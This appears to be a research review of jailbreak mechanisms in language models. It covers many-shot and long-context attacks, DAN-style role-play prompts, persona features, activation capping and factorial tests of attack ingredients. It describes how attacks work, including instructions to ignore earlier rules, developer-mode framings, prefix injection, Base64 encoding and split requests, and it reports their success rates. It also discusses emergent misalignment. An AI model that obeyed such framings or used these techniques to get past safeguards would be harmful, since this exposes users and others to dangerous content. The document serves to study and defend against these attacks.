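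On the Llama models, harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones. With eight examples, the jailbreak succeeded on Llama 3.1 70B about 90% of the time when the examples were harmless and about 4% when they were harmful. Meta has said it trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaks, which is a likely reason. That training would have covered runs of harmful answers, but probably not a jailbreak instruction followed by harmless answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. This suggests a gap in the training that has more to do with the prompt's content than its length.

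#### One example, copied hundreds of times

The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its built-in filters off, also distinguish the effect of context length from the effect of content. Varied harmful examples raised the success rate from 14% with no examples to 46% with four. The rate then fell to 28% with eight and stayed between 21% and 38% up to 512 examples.

The rate fell from 14% to 0.8% with another set, Harmful-Same-512, which fills the context with copies of one harmful exchange. The appendix lists five harmful questions used this way, and the researchers ran each experiment five times, so each run probably repeated a different question.

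At 512 examples, both prompts were equally long and full of harmful answers, but the one that repeated a single answer succeeded on almost no requests, while the other succeeded on 31%. So on this model, a long prompt full of harmful answers wasn't enough to weaken refusal. This fits the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking, because copies of one answer give little evidence that the assistant would answer a different question. However, repetition worked well on Llama 3.1 70B, so the account doesn't explain every model's behaviour.

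### Plain requests inside harmless books

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested length more cleanly, without examples of compliance or a jailbreak instruction. They inserted a harmful request, word for word, at a random point in text from books, then used a neutral question at the end to ask the model to describe the complete procedure. They tested 15 models with 100 requests.

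On average, 100% of responses were safe with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%.

These averages may slightly overstate the models' safety. A response counted as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful purpose, so a model that failed to find the request counted as safe. When the researchers hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b handled 95% correctly with no book text but 75% with 64,000 tokens of it. Some of its 99% safety score at that length could come from missed requests.

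The models did much worse when Fu and colleagues split each harmful request into pieces that the model had to combine. The average share of safe responses was 55% with no book text, 43% with 16,000 tokens and 42% with 64,000. Much of the weakness was therefore present without the book text, and adding text made it worse on average. The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-Next's share of safe responses rose from 44% to 60% with the added text.

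On the hardest kind of split request, GPT-oss-20b's safe responses fell from 86% to 40% as the text grew to 64,000 tokens. It solved every equivalent harmless puzzle at each length, so it could still combine the pieces, and a general decline in ability can't explain why it refused less often.

More reasoning made responses safer. With 64,000 tokens of book text, the larger GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. With no book text, the figures were 72% and 92%. Recognising harm in these prompts evidently takes some reasoning, and long inputs seem to make models less likely to do it. Safety training may have taught models to refuse harmful requests that are stated directly, but not ones they must piece together.

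### Related documents

Real long prompts usually contain text about the subject of the request. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired harmful instructions with web documents on the same topic, averaging about 5,400 words. GPT-4o responded safely to 74% of the instructions alone and 40% with the documents. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a case with a document counted as safe only if the model responded safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after.

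To separate length from relevance, Lu and colleagues replaced the documents in 400 cases with random words or unrelated documents of the same length. All four models in this test were least safe with the related documents, and about as safe with random words as with unrelated documents.

They then varied the length in another 200 cases, keeping the most relevant passages in the shorter versions. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell sharply with the first 500 words and hardly changed after that. The Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. But the added passages were about the harmful topic, so the Llama result could come from the extra information on that topic as well as from the extra length.

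### Training on long inputs

If poor coverage of long inputs in safety data is one cause, adding long inputs to that data should help. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this purpose, also called *LongSafety*. It has about 17,000 examples with safe responses, and the examples average 40,900 tokens. Some pair a harmful question with a harmless context, while in others part or all of the context is harmful.

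They also made a short version with the same questions and responses but without the long context. They mixed each version with general long-input training data and trained two models on the result. The table shows how often the models chose the safe response in a multiple-choice test with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Safety data added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
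| An ordinary short safety dataset | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| Same questions and responses, no long context | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Full long-context data | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Training on the long data helped, but nearly two-thirds of the improvement also appeared without the long contexts. That share must come from the questions and responses, or from the general training data. Only the remaining four or five points could come from training on long inputs.

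Even those points may not reflect a gap specific to length. On short adversarial prompts, training on the full data raised Llama's safety score from 6% to 34%, while training on the short version raised it only to 14%. Training on the long examples apparently helped with short prompts too. The main test also has a weakness, since picking the safe response from a list of four is easier than refusing in one's own words.

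### When the model gets worse at everything

A model that struggles with long inputs may refuse less without becoming more dangerous. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues tested this in *When Refusals Fail* (2025) with AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. They gave the agents harmful tasks and padded them with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions.

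With random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to about 40% according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most the researchers could use with it.

On harmless versions of the same tasks, Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Its score on the harmful tasks also collapsed, so it was refusing less but not doing more harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals.

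Both models also got worse faster when the padding came after the task, which put more text between the instructions and the agent's first action. This suggests that distance from the request contributes to the decline.

### When the request gets lost

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues looked more closely at whether models lose track of the request in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026). They sent 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. Access to tools raised the rate of failure to refuse for every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

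Repeating the request and image just before the final answer made all the models refuse more often, even though it lengthened the context, so length can't be the whole problem. The result is similar to Zhang and colleagues' finding that models refuse again when software reopens the assistant's turn. In both cases, the model becomes more likely to refuse when the text just before its answer resembles the situation it was trained on.

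However, repeating a harmful request might encourage refusal in any prompt. To show that repetition works by restoring lost attention, researchers would also need to repeat the request in short prompts without tools. If refusals rose just as much there, lost attention would not explain the increase.

Takehi and colleagues also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that is going to refuse may stop early, while one that has started to help keeps using tools. A better test would fix the number of calls in advance. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original image, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool, so the new detail from zooming in did not cause the failures.

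A model's own concessions can also accumulate in a long transcript. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracked conversations of up to 101 messages. The assistant's replies became less safe even as the simulated user's messages became safer, and for Gemma 4 26B the share of safe replies fell to 15%. Once a model has given in, its earlier answers act much like the examples in a many-shot prompt, so a decline in safety over a long conversation is poor evidence that length itself weakens refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, found that some agents refuse at first but later do the harmful task anyway. This was uncommon in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones.

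None of these studies has all the controls needed to isolate the effect of length. A test with those controls would put a plain harmful request at the end of the prompt, with no jailbreak instruction, and vary the length and content of the filler separately. It would also put harmless requests in the same position to detect a general decline in performance, and keep prompts well below each model's context limit. If examples of compliance weakened refusal but harmless text of the same length did not, length would not be a cause on its own, though it could still strengthen the effect of the examples.

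## Why does playing a character change what a model will answer?

In a role-play jailbreak, the model writes its whole answer, the prompt can be fairly short, and the harmful request is in plain words. In 2023, several leading models gave answers in character that they otherwise refused to give. The character itself may have caused this, or it may just have been a convenient way to present a long list of instructions.

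### How DAN prompts developed

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts.

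The oldest large group consists of the original DAN prompt and its close variants. These prompts average 426 tokens and tell ChatGPT repeatedly that it is now a character named DAN who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. The most typical one also sets up a game in which DAN gains points for answering in character and loses them for refusing. If DAN breaks character, the user will remind it.

Later prompts were more elaborate. Prompts in another large group average 934 tokens. They claim that a special developer mode is on, tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and require it to invent an answer when it doesn't know one. Some prompts have the model play two characters, one who answers normally and one who always contradicts the first. Others describe an imaginary world or computer and place the harmful request inside it.

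Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreak prompts from each large group on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model answered 5% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% on average with one. The best prompt got it to answer all of them. Longer prompts weren't reliably better. The rank correlation between length and success was 0.156, which chance could easily produce with 55 prompts (p = 0.26).

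### What the prompts are made of

Most DAN-style prompts combine several of the ingredients below. The table gives the most likely source of each one's effect.

| Ingredient | Likely source of its effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to adopt a character | Instruction following | Developers train models to go along with harmless role-play |
| Demand to stay in character | Instruction following, then continuation | A refusal breaks a rule, and after a few answers it also breaks a pattern |
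| Fixed answer format | Continuation | After a label with the character's name, the likeliest next words are the character's |
| Fictional frame | Thin coverage | Safety data may contain few refusals inside stories or games |

Wei and colleagues explained DAN as a case of competing objectives. The prompt exploits the model's training to follow instructions by giving it detailed directions for playing the part. It also exploits the model's training to predict text by making the answer open with DAN's name. The name works like prefix injection but looks even more harmless than an agreeable opening, so the model is less likely to refuse to write it.

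A format with two characters goes further because the model can refuse under the first label and then answer under the second, so a refusal no longer rules out an answer. Lyu and colleagues' insertion attack showed that a refusal earlier in the text gives little protection against what comes after it, which may be why this format works.

The role of coverage is harder to judge. Role-play is more common than Base64 instructions. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts about games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. A model has probably been trained on many such prompts, nearly all with willing answers. Its safety data may lack examples where the same set-up comes with a harmful request and a refusal. If so, there is a gap in coverage, but the training on harmless role-play also pushes the model to comply, which makes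 the two explanations especially hard to separate.

### Popular role-play prompts in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested four of the most popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website in April 2023. Each combined a character with rules about ignoring restrictions and a fixed label for the answer. The table shows how many of the 32 harmful requests each model answered. The last column shows whether Claude also answered a harmless question about a unicorn in the same format.

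| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Claude answered the harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, an immoral character | 97% | 75% | 0% | No |
| Developer mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% | No |

AIM did about as well on a larger set of 317 requests, with 86% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude.

All four prompts worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the more capable GPT-4, the opposite of what happened with Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo could easily play a character, so a lack of ability didn't protect it this time. GPT-4's safety training was also more effective. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

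Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. They write that every role-play attack on Claude failed, but their results show that it answered three times out of 32 under an attack called "developer mode with a rant". That prompt asks for a lecture about content policy, then a fixed sentence dismissing it, and then the answer. It may have got past Claude's training because the model could begin by objecting.

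### What blocking a format achieves

Claude refused the harmless question under two of the prompts, which suggests it had learned to refuse those formats whatever the request. The evidence is slight because it comes from only one harmless question, but Shen and colleagues found the same thing in an OpenAI model.

Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of jailbreak prompts from the large groups fell from 67% to 10%. The rate for the same questions without a jailbreak hardly changed. The November version also refused to add one and one when the question came inside a blocked prompt. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves.

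Introducing typos into 5% of the words weakened this safeguard, raising the average jailbreak success rate from 10% to 39% and the rate for the most effective prompt from 48% to 78%. The typos didn't change the character or the request, so the safeguard must have relied heavily on the wording.

Training against a format doesn't have to make a model refuse harmless questions in that format. Under the two developer-mode prompts, Claude answered the harmless question and still refused nearly all the harmful ones. Apparently, it could accept the format and judge the request separately.

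However, Claude remained vulnerable to other formats. It answered 47% of the requests when they were hidden among unrelated tasks. Base64 worked on 38%, and on 66% when combined with a dictated opening and rules against refusing. The dictated opening and the rules exploit the same tendency to follow instructions and continue a text that Wei and colleagues saw in DAN. For every request, at least one attack worked. So Claude probably resisted role-play because its training covered that kind of prompt, not because the balance between safety and its other objectives had changed in general.

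### The assistant as a character

Another explanation starts from the idea that the ordinary assistant is also a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue that a language model learns in pretraining to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Later training picks out one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. In a chat, the model predicts the Assistant's lines much as it would a character's lines in a story. They credit the basic idea to several earlier writers.

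One simple way to write this down is

P(harmful answer | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(harmful answer | prompt, c)

where the sum runs over the characters c who might be speaking. Suppose there are only two, an Assistant who gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and an unrestricted character who does so 90% of the time. If an ordinary prompt makes the Assistant 99% likely, the chance of a harmful answer is about 2%. If a role-play prompt cuts that likelihood to 20%, the chance rises to 72%, although the Assistant is exactly as careful as before.

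In many-shot jailbreaking, the examples are evidence about who is speaking, while a role-play prompt names the speaker directly. Prefilling also provides evidence about the speaker, because an answer that starts by complying probably comes from someone willing to finish it.

On this view, safety training mainly teaches the model that the Assistant refuses, so it would leave gaps for other characters as well as for some formats and topics. Role-play would also create a conflict between refusing and accurately predicting the new character's words, which would not include a refusal. The two usual explanations, gaps in training coverage and conflicting objectives, would therefore both be partly right.

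The account makes some predictions that don't follow if these prompts work only because they are unfamiliar. A prompt's effect should depend on what the character is like, so a kind character should be safer than a cruel one even if both are equally unusual. A role-play jailbreak should activate patterns that the model learned from similar characters in ordinary text. It should also be possible to stop the jailbreak without changing the prompt, by moving the model's activity back towards the Assistant.

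If a model answers as a character, rewarding an answer in training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. The effect disappears if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then just being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. If they are right, developers can train a model to play villains on request without making the model itself malicious.

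### A feature for toxic characters

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a pattern of this kind inside GPT-4o. The researchers found it using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on the activity of GPT-4o's base version, so its 2.1 million features reflect what the model learned from ordinary text before safety training.

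They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and looked for features that had become more active. They named the feature with the strongest effect on malicious answers "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they raised its activation in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. Lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious answers.

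The same feature responds to role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and 15,000 harmless instructions, and recorded the feature's highest activation on each. Another model picked out the jailbreaks that described a rule-breaking character in detail. To measure how well the feature separated these from other prompts, they used the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a simple meaning:

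AUROC = P(activation on a random persona jailbreak > activation on a random other prompt)

The toxic persona feature scored 0.96 at separating persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts, which means it would be more active on the jailbreak in 96% of randomly chosen pairs. It scored 0.93 at separating persona jailbreaks from jailbreaks that did not use a persona. A feature that carried no information would score 0.5, and one that separated the groups perfectly would score 1.

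The second score matters more for the character account, because a feature that detected any attempt to break the rules would respond about equally to both kinds of jailbreak. But Shen and colleagues' collection contains only 1,405 jailbreaks, so a set of 15,000 must either reuse them with different questions or include many ordinary prompts, and ordinary prompts would make the second comparison easier.

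The harmless prompts were also plain instructions rather than role-play. The feature may respond to descriptions of nasty characters, whether or not the model is asked to play them. Changing the feature altered GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions, but that experiment didn't test whether lowering its activation would stop a role-play jailbreak.

Some more direct evidence that models can take on these characters comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini with rewards for bad advice. In some chains of thought, the model then named the character it was playing, and one of the names was DAN. That name meant nothing to models in 2022, but this model had probably learned about DAN from text about jailbreaks.

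Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of activity in a model that control its character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all strengthen or weaken the same patterns. This suggests that a role-play prompt and harmful fine-tuning can change a model's character in partly the same way.

### Distance from the default assistant

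Toxic characters are only one region of a much larger space, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over its answers. They then defined a direction, the Assistant Axis:

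v = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the other roles

This direction was close to the one along which the roles differed most. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were far from it. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models toward the assistant's end, the models' text more often described helpful human professions, such as therapist or consultant. The assistant therefore seems to build on kinds of people the model had already learned to represent in pretraining, as Marks and colleagues' account would predict.

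The researchers also tested role-play jailbreaks, using 1,100 combinations of a harmful character and a harmful question, with the character in the system prompt. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Moving the models' activity towards the assistant's end of the axis made harmful answers much less common.

Restoring the assistant's usual activity evidently did more than make the models refuse again. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and in most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Llama, playing an environmental extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks when asked how to disrupt businesses. After the change, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

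#### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues tested characters without a purpose-built jailbreak. They gave Qwen a role from their general list and an unrelated first question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. They tested 2,750 combinations of role and first question, with 440 harmful questions for each.

Qwen gave harmful answers in the second turn more often when its first answer was farther from the assistant's end of the axis, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Roles close to the assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. Among more distant roles, the choice of character made a large difference. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

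This supports the prediction that the kind of character matters. If unfamiliar roles only put the model outside its safety training, the angel should have been about as dangerous as the demon. Moving the model outside the assistant's usual range seems to make harmful answers possible, and the character then determines how likely they are.

#### Drift without a jailbreak

Models can also leave the assistant's range without being asked to play a character. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed close to it when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away when talking with emotionally vulnerable users or philosophizing about their own nature. In one case, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

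The latest user message largely predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but barely predicted how far that answer would move from the previous one (R² of 0.10). The character the model plays therefore depends heavily on the latest message. An ordinary question can return the model to its assistant character, which may be why DAN prompts include reminders to stay in character.

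Lu and colleagues saw this happen in a conversation that began by telling Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen at first gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the assistant's range, even though the instruction to play the broker was still in the conversation. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

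### Is the character only a pretext?

According to the opposing reading, the model is just obeying a dense set of instructions, and the character is an excuse for including them. A comparison by Wei and colleagues appears to support this. GPT-4 answered none of the 32 requests when the Evil Confidant text was in the user's message, but 53% of them when the same text was in the system prompt. Developers normally give a model its instructions in the system prompt, so moving the text there changed only its authority, not the character.

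This result is less decisive than it looks. Developers also usually use the system prompt to tell a model who it is, so text placed there may be better at establishing a character. Or OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against this popular prompt in user messages but not in system prompts, in which case training coverage would explain the difference.

Instructions can work without a character. The most successful prompt in the same study combined Base64, a dictated opening for the reply, style rules and a request for website content, and it got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests. The researchers tested each role-play prompt as a whole, so their results can't show how much the character added to the rules and labels around it.

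The experiments on open-weight models are harder to explain by obedience alone. Lu and colleagues' general roles had no dense set of rules for getting around a refusal, yet some of them made harmful answers more common. Even if the model was obeying an instruction to behave like a demon, it had to predict what a demon would do. That is close to the character account, so the two explanations differ mainly in emphasis.

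Playing a character is easier to distinguish from obeying the user when the character conflicts with the user's request. Shen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5, playing a character, refused to write political campaign emails because they had nothing to do with the character's purpose. It wrote the same emails without the jailbreak. A prompt that merely gave the model permission to answer should not have caused this refusal. The model may still have been obeying the prompt's description of the character, but it was no longer simply doing what the user asked.

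The insider-trading conversation supports the same conclusion, because Qwen began to refuse while the instruction remained in place. But it is only one conversation, and later messages had pushed the instruction farther back in the text, which could have weakened its effect even without a character.

### Keeping the model near the assistant

If leaving the assistant's usual range makes role-play jailbreaks possible, a developer could try to stop the model from going too far. Lu and colleagues' method, activation capping, changes the activity h at a given layer as follows:

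h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h · v measures how far the activity points towards the assistant, and τ is the lowest value the method allows. If h · v is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes, so the model should work as before for most prompts within the normal range. Suppose instead that h · v is 2, τ is 5 and v has length 1. The minimum is then −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the value back up to 5.

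Lu and colleagues set τ at about the average value for the default assistant and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. One of these tests measures instruction following, so the cap did not work by making the models less obedient in general. This is further evidence against obedience as the only cause, although the test might miss a loss of obedience that occurs only when the model plays a distant character.

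If the cap reduced harmful answers by 60% from starting rates of 65% to 89%, the models would still give harmful answers to between 26% and 35% of the prompts, compared with 4.5% or less for plain questions. Some of these jailbreaks may work through instructions rather than a change of character, or the axis may capture only part of what makes the assistant refuse. The researchers also chose the settings that did best on these kinds of tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. The tests included no frontier models and no models that used reasoning.

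Developers could also try to give the Assistant a better character. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, and cite a 2026 experiment in which more such text in pretraining produced better-behaved assistants. This should help most when the Assistant is answering. It is less clear how much it would help against a prompt that replaces the Assistant with another character.

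### Safeguards that apply to every character

Filters avoid this problem because they can check the text regardless of which character wrote it, but those available in 2023 were not very good at this. When Shen and colleagues added OpenAI's moderation filter to GPT-3.5, the average success rate of jailbreaks fell by only 9 percentage points, from 68.5%. Two other filters lowered it by 3 and 2 points. OpenAI's filter did better against the most effective prompts, lowering their success rate by 43 points.

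Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training can also build the equivalent of a content filter into the model itself, which applies to whatever the model writes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a set of instructions for producing a biological weapon, as plain text with no chat formatting. The Assistant was not speaking in this text, and a pure text predictor would have continued the list, but Claude always changed the subject.

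In another test, the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote for the user. The prompt described two tasks, one harmless and one very harmful, with a coin toss to decide between them, and stopped just before the user announced the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

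Safety training can therefore affect what characters other than the Assistant say, at least for extreme requests. In the formula for possible speakers, it can lower the chance of a harmful answer from every character, as well as making the Assistant the most likely speaker. A role-play prompt should have much less effect on a request that the model has learned to avoid answering as any character.

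## How can the contributions of the two causes be told apart?

A single role-play prompt can give the model rules to follow, set up a pattern to continue and use a format that safety training never covered. Prefilled and many-shot prompts also make several changes at once. Researchers can therefore learn little about why an attack works from its overall success rate. They have to change one thing at a time and compare the result with what each explanation predicts. The table lists five ways to do this.

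| Test | Prediction if conflict is the cause | Prediction if a coverage gap is the cause | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one ingredient | Success falls when the pull towards compliance goes, even if the format stays unfamiliar | Success falls when the format becomes familiar, even if the pull stays | One ingredient may do two jobs, or another may make up for its loss |
| Try every combination of ingredients | The pull raises success in familiar and unfamiliar formats | An unfamiliar format raises success with or without the pull | Whether effects "reinforce" each other depends on the scale |
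| Train on one variant and test others | Shifting the balance towards safety helps against every attack with the same pull | New examples help only against similar inputs | New refusals widen coverage and shift the balance together |
| Increase the dose | Success climbs steadily, and ordinary refusal training leaves the slope alone | Success climbs once the dose leaves the range in the safety data | Length and style change along with the dose |
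| Look inside the model | A signal that the request is harmful remains, but refusal weakens | The harm signal is missing | A detector can fail on unfamiliar text |

A mixed cause should produce some of both patterns.

### Removing one ingredient

Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack is the standard example of a coverage gap, but it combines a request written in Base64 with an instruction to answer in Base64. Wei and colleagues tested each part separately on their 32 harmful requests.

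| What was in Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 0% |
| The answer only | 6% | 3% |
| The request only | 9% | 0% |
| Both | 34% | 38% |

If the attack worked only because safety training lacked encoded requests, encoding the request should have been enough. Yet most of the effect on GPT-4, and all of it on Claude, disappeared when the model could answer in plain text. The number of answers fell from 11 to 3 on GPT-4 (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test) and from 12 to none on Claude, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

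Wei and colleagues conclude that what the model has already written affects whether it refuses. Prefix injection relies on the same effect. An answer that has begun in Base64 is unlikely to turn into a standard refusal, so even the Base64 attack, a coverage failure, seems to involve continuation.

The test shows that the format of the answer matters, but a coverage gap on the output side could explain this as well as a pull to continue. In one published example, GPT-4 received an encoded request about money laundering, decoded it into English and then refused. Writing the request out in English put the model back in a situation that its safety training covered. Asking for Base64 output discourages that step. Refusals in Base64 are also probably as rare in safety data as requests in Base64.

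Removing one ingredient at a time can also hide a real cause, because if either of two ingredients is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing and both look irrelevant. An attack can fail because the model doesn't understand it. When Wei and colleagues combined Base64 with two other techniques, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no harmful answers, but all 32 of its responses were unclear, and it failed a harmless question in the same format. A removal test needs such harmless questions to show whether the model resisted the attack or didn't understand it.

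### A worked example with three ingredients

That combined attack used prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 in one prompt. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of the first two techniques to conflict and that of Base64 to coverage, so the result might seem to show whether the two causes reinforce each other.

Suppose each technique has its own independent chance of working on a request, and the combination works if at least one of them does. On GPT-4, the techniques succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests, so the predicted rate for the combination is

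1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.61

On GPT-4, the actual rate was 56%, lower than predicted. On Claude v1.3, the separate rates were 0%, 16% and 38%, which give a predicted rate of about 48%, but the actual rate was 66%. The techniques seem to interfere with each other on GPT-4 and reinforce each other on Claude.

A sample of 32 requests is too small to be confident in either conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 72% for GPT-4's result and 48% to 80% for Claude's. The predictions come from equally small samples, and if the runs are treated as independent, the 18-point gap on Claude has a standard error of about 12 points. The GPT-4 result also depends on how to count the 9% of responses that Wei and colleagues marked as unclear. Counting them as answers would raise the rate from below the prediction to 66%, which is above it.

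The other problem is that some requests are easier than others, and a larger sample would not fix this. If every technique worked on the same easy requests, at least one technique would work on only 34% of requests to GPT-4. If each technique worked on different requests, at least one would work on 81%. An observed rate of 56% for the combined techniques could therefore mean that they reinforce each other strongly or not at all.

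Requests can differ widely in difficulty, and averaging over them can hide opposite effects. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses without any attack ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Jailbreaks lowered the rate for sexual content to 17.67% but raised it in every other category.

The Claude result does show that at least four requests needed more than one technique. The techniques got answers to 0, 5 and 12 of the requests when used separately, which is at most 17 different requests, and to 21 when combined.

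This still doesn't show that the causes amplify each other. Suppose a model complies with a request only when the pressure reaches ten units, and two techniques supply six each. The techniques then work together but not alone, even though their effects only add. Another possible explanation is that the extra instructions helped Claude handle the encoded format. Under Base64 alone, it failed to answer a harmless question about a unicorn, but it answered correctly under the combination.

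#### What "no interaction" means

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of programming prompts, defines the interaction of three factors as

I = actual result − (baseline + effect of each factor alone)

This definition adds percentage points. Other researchers add log-odds because probabilities can't go above 100%. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The two definitions give different predictions for the combined attack when there is no interaction.

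| Meaning of "no interaction" | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 61% | 48% |
| Percentage points add | 75% | 54% |
| Log-odds add | 98% | Undefined, because a rate was 0% |
| Actual result | 56% | 66% |

On GPT-4, the shortfall is 5 or 42 points, depending on the definition. Researchers who report that two causes reinforce each other need to say which definition they used, and preferably they should choose it before seeing the results.

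Wei and colleagues also tested only five of the eight possible combinations of the three ingredients, counting the plain request. The most useful missing comparison is a plain English prompt with both prefix injection and refusal suppression. It would have shown how much the two conflict techniques achieve in a familiar format, and so how much Base64 adds to them.

### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of factors. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used one to study role-play prompts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They divided each prompt into a persona, a fictional or professional scenario, and a closing section with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations on open-weight models, using four role-play templates and 457 harmful requests. The next table shows the average rate of harmful answers from Llama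 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B when the prompt had no persona.

| | No closing rules | Closing rules |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 13.9% | 26.4% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 65.8% |

The scenario alone added about 5 points and the rules alone about 12, but together they added 52. This is reinforcement under all three definitions, since even the highest prediction for the bottom right cell, which assumes independent chances, is about 41%. The pattern closely resembles the invented example of a mixed cause at the start of this report.

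A persona added only 3.7 points alone, but 14 points when added to the scenario and rules, bringing the total to 80.2%. Testing each ingredient separately would have badly underestimated all of them.

With the persona present, however, Chowdhury and colleagues found a negative interaction between scenario and rules when they averaged over four models. Prompts with a persona and one other ingredient may already have succeeded so often that there was less room for improvement. Alternatively, the negative sign may reflect judging errors. The judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain, and in the worst case, relabelling these could reverse the sign of either interaction. The large gains from adding the scenario to the rules, or the rules to the scenario, would remain.

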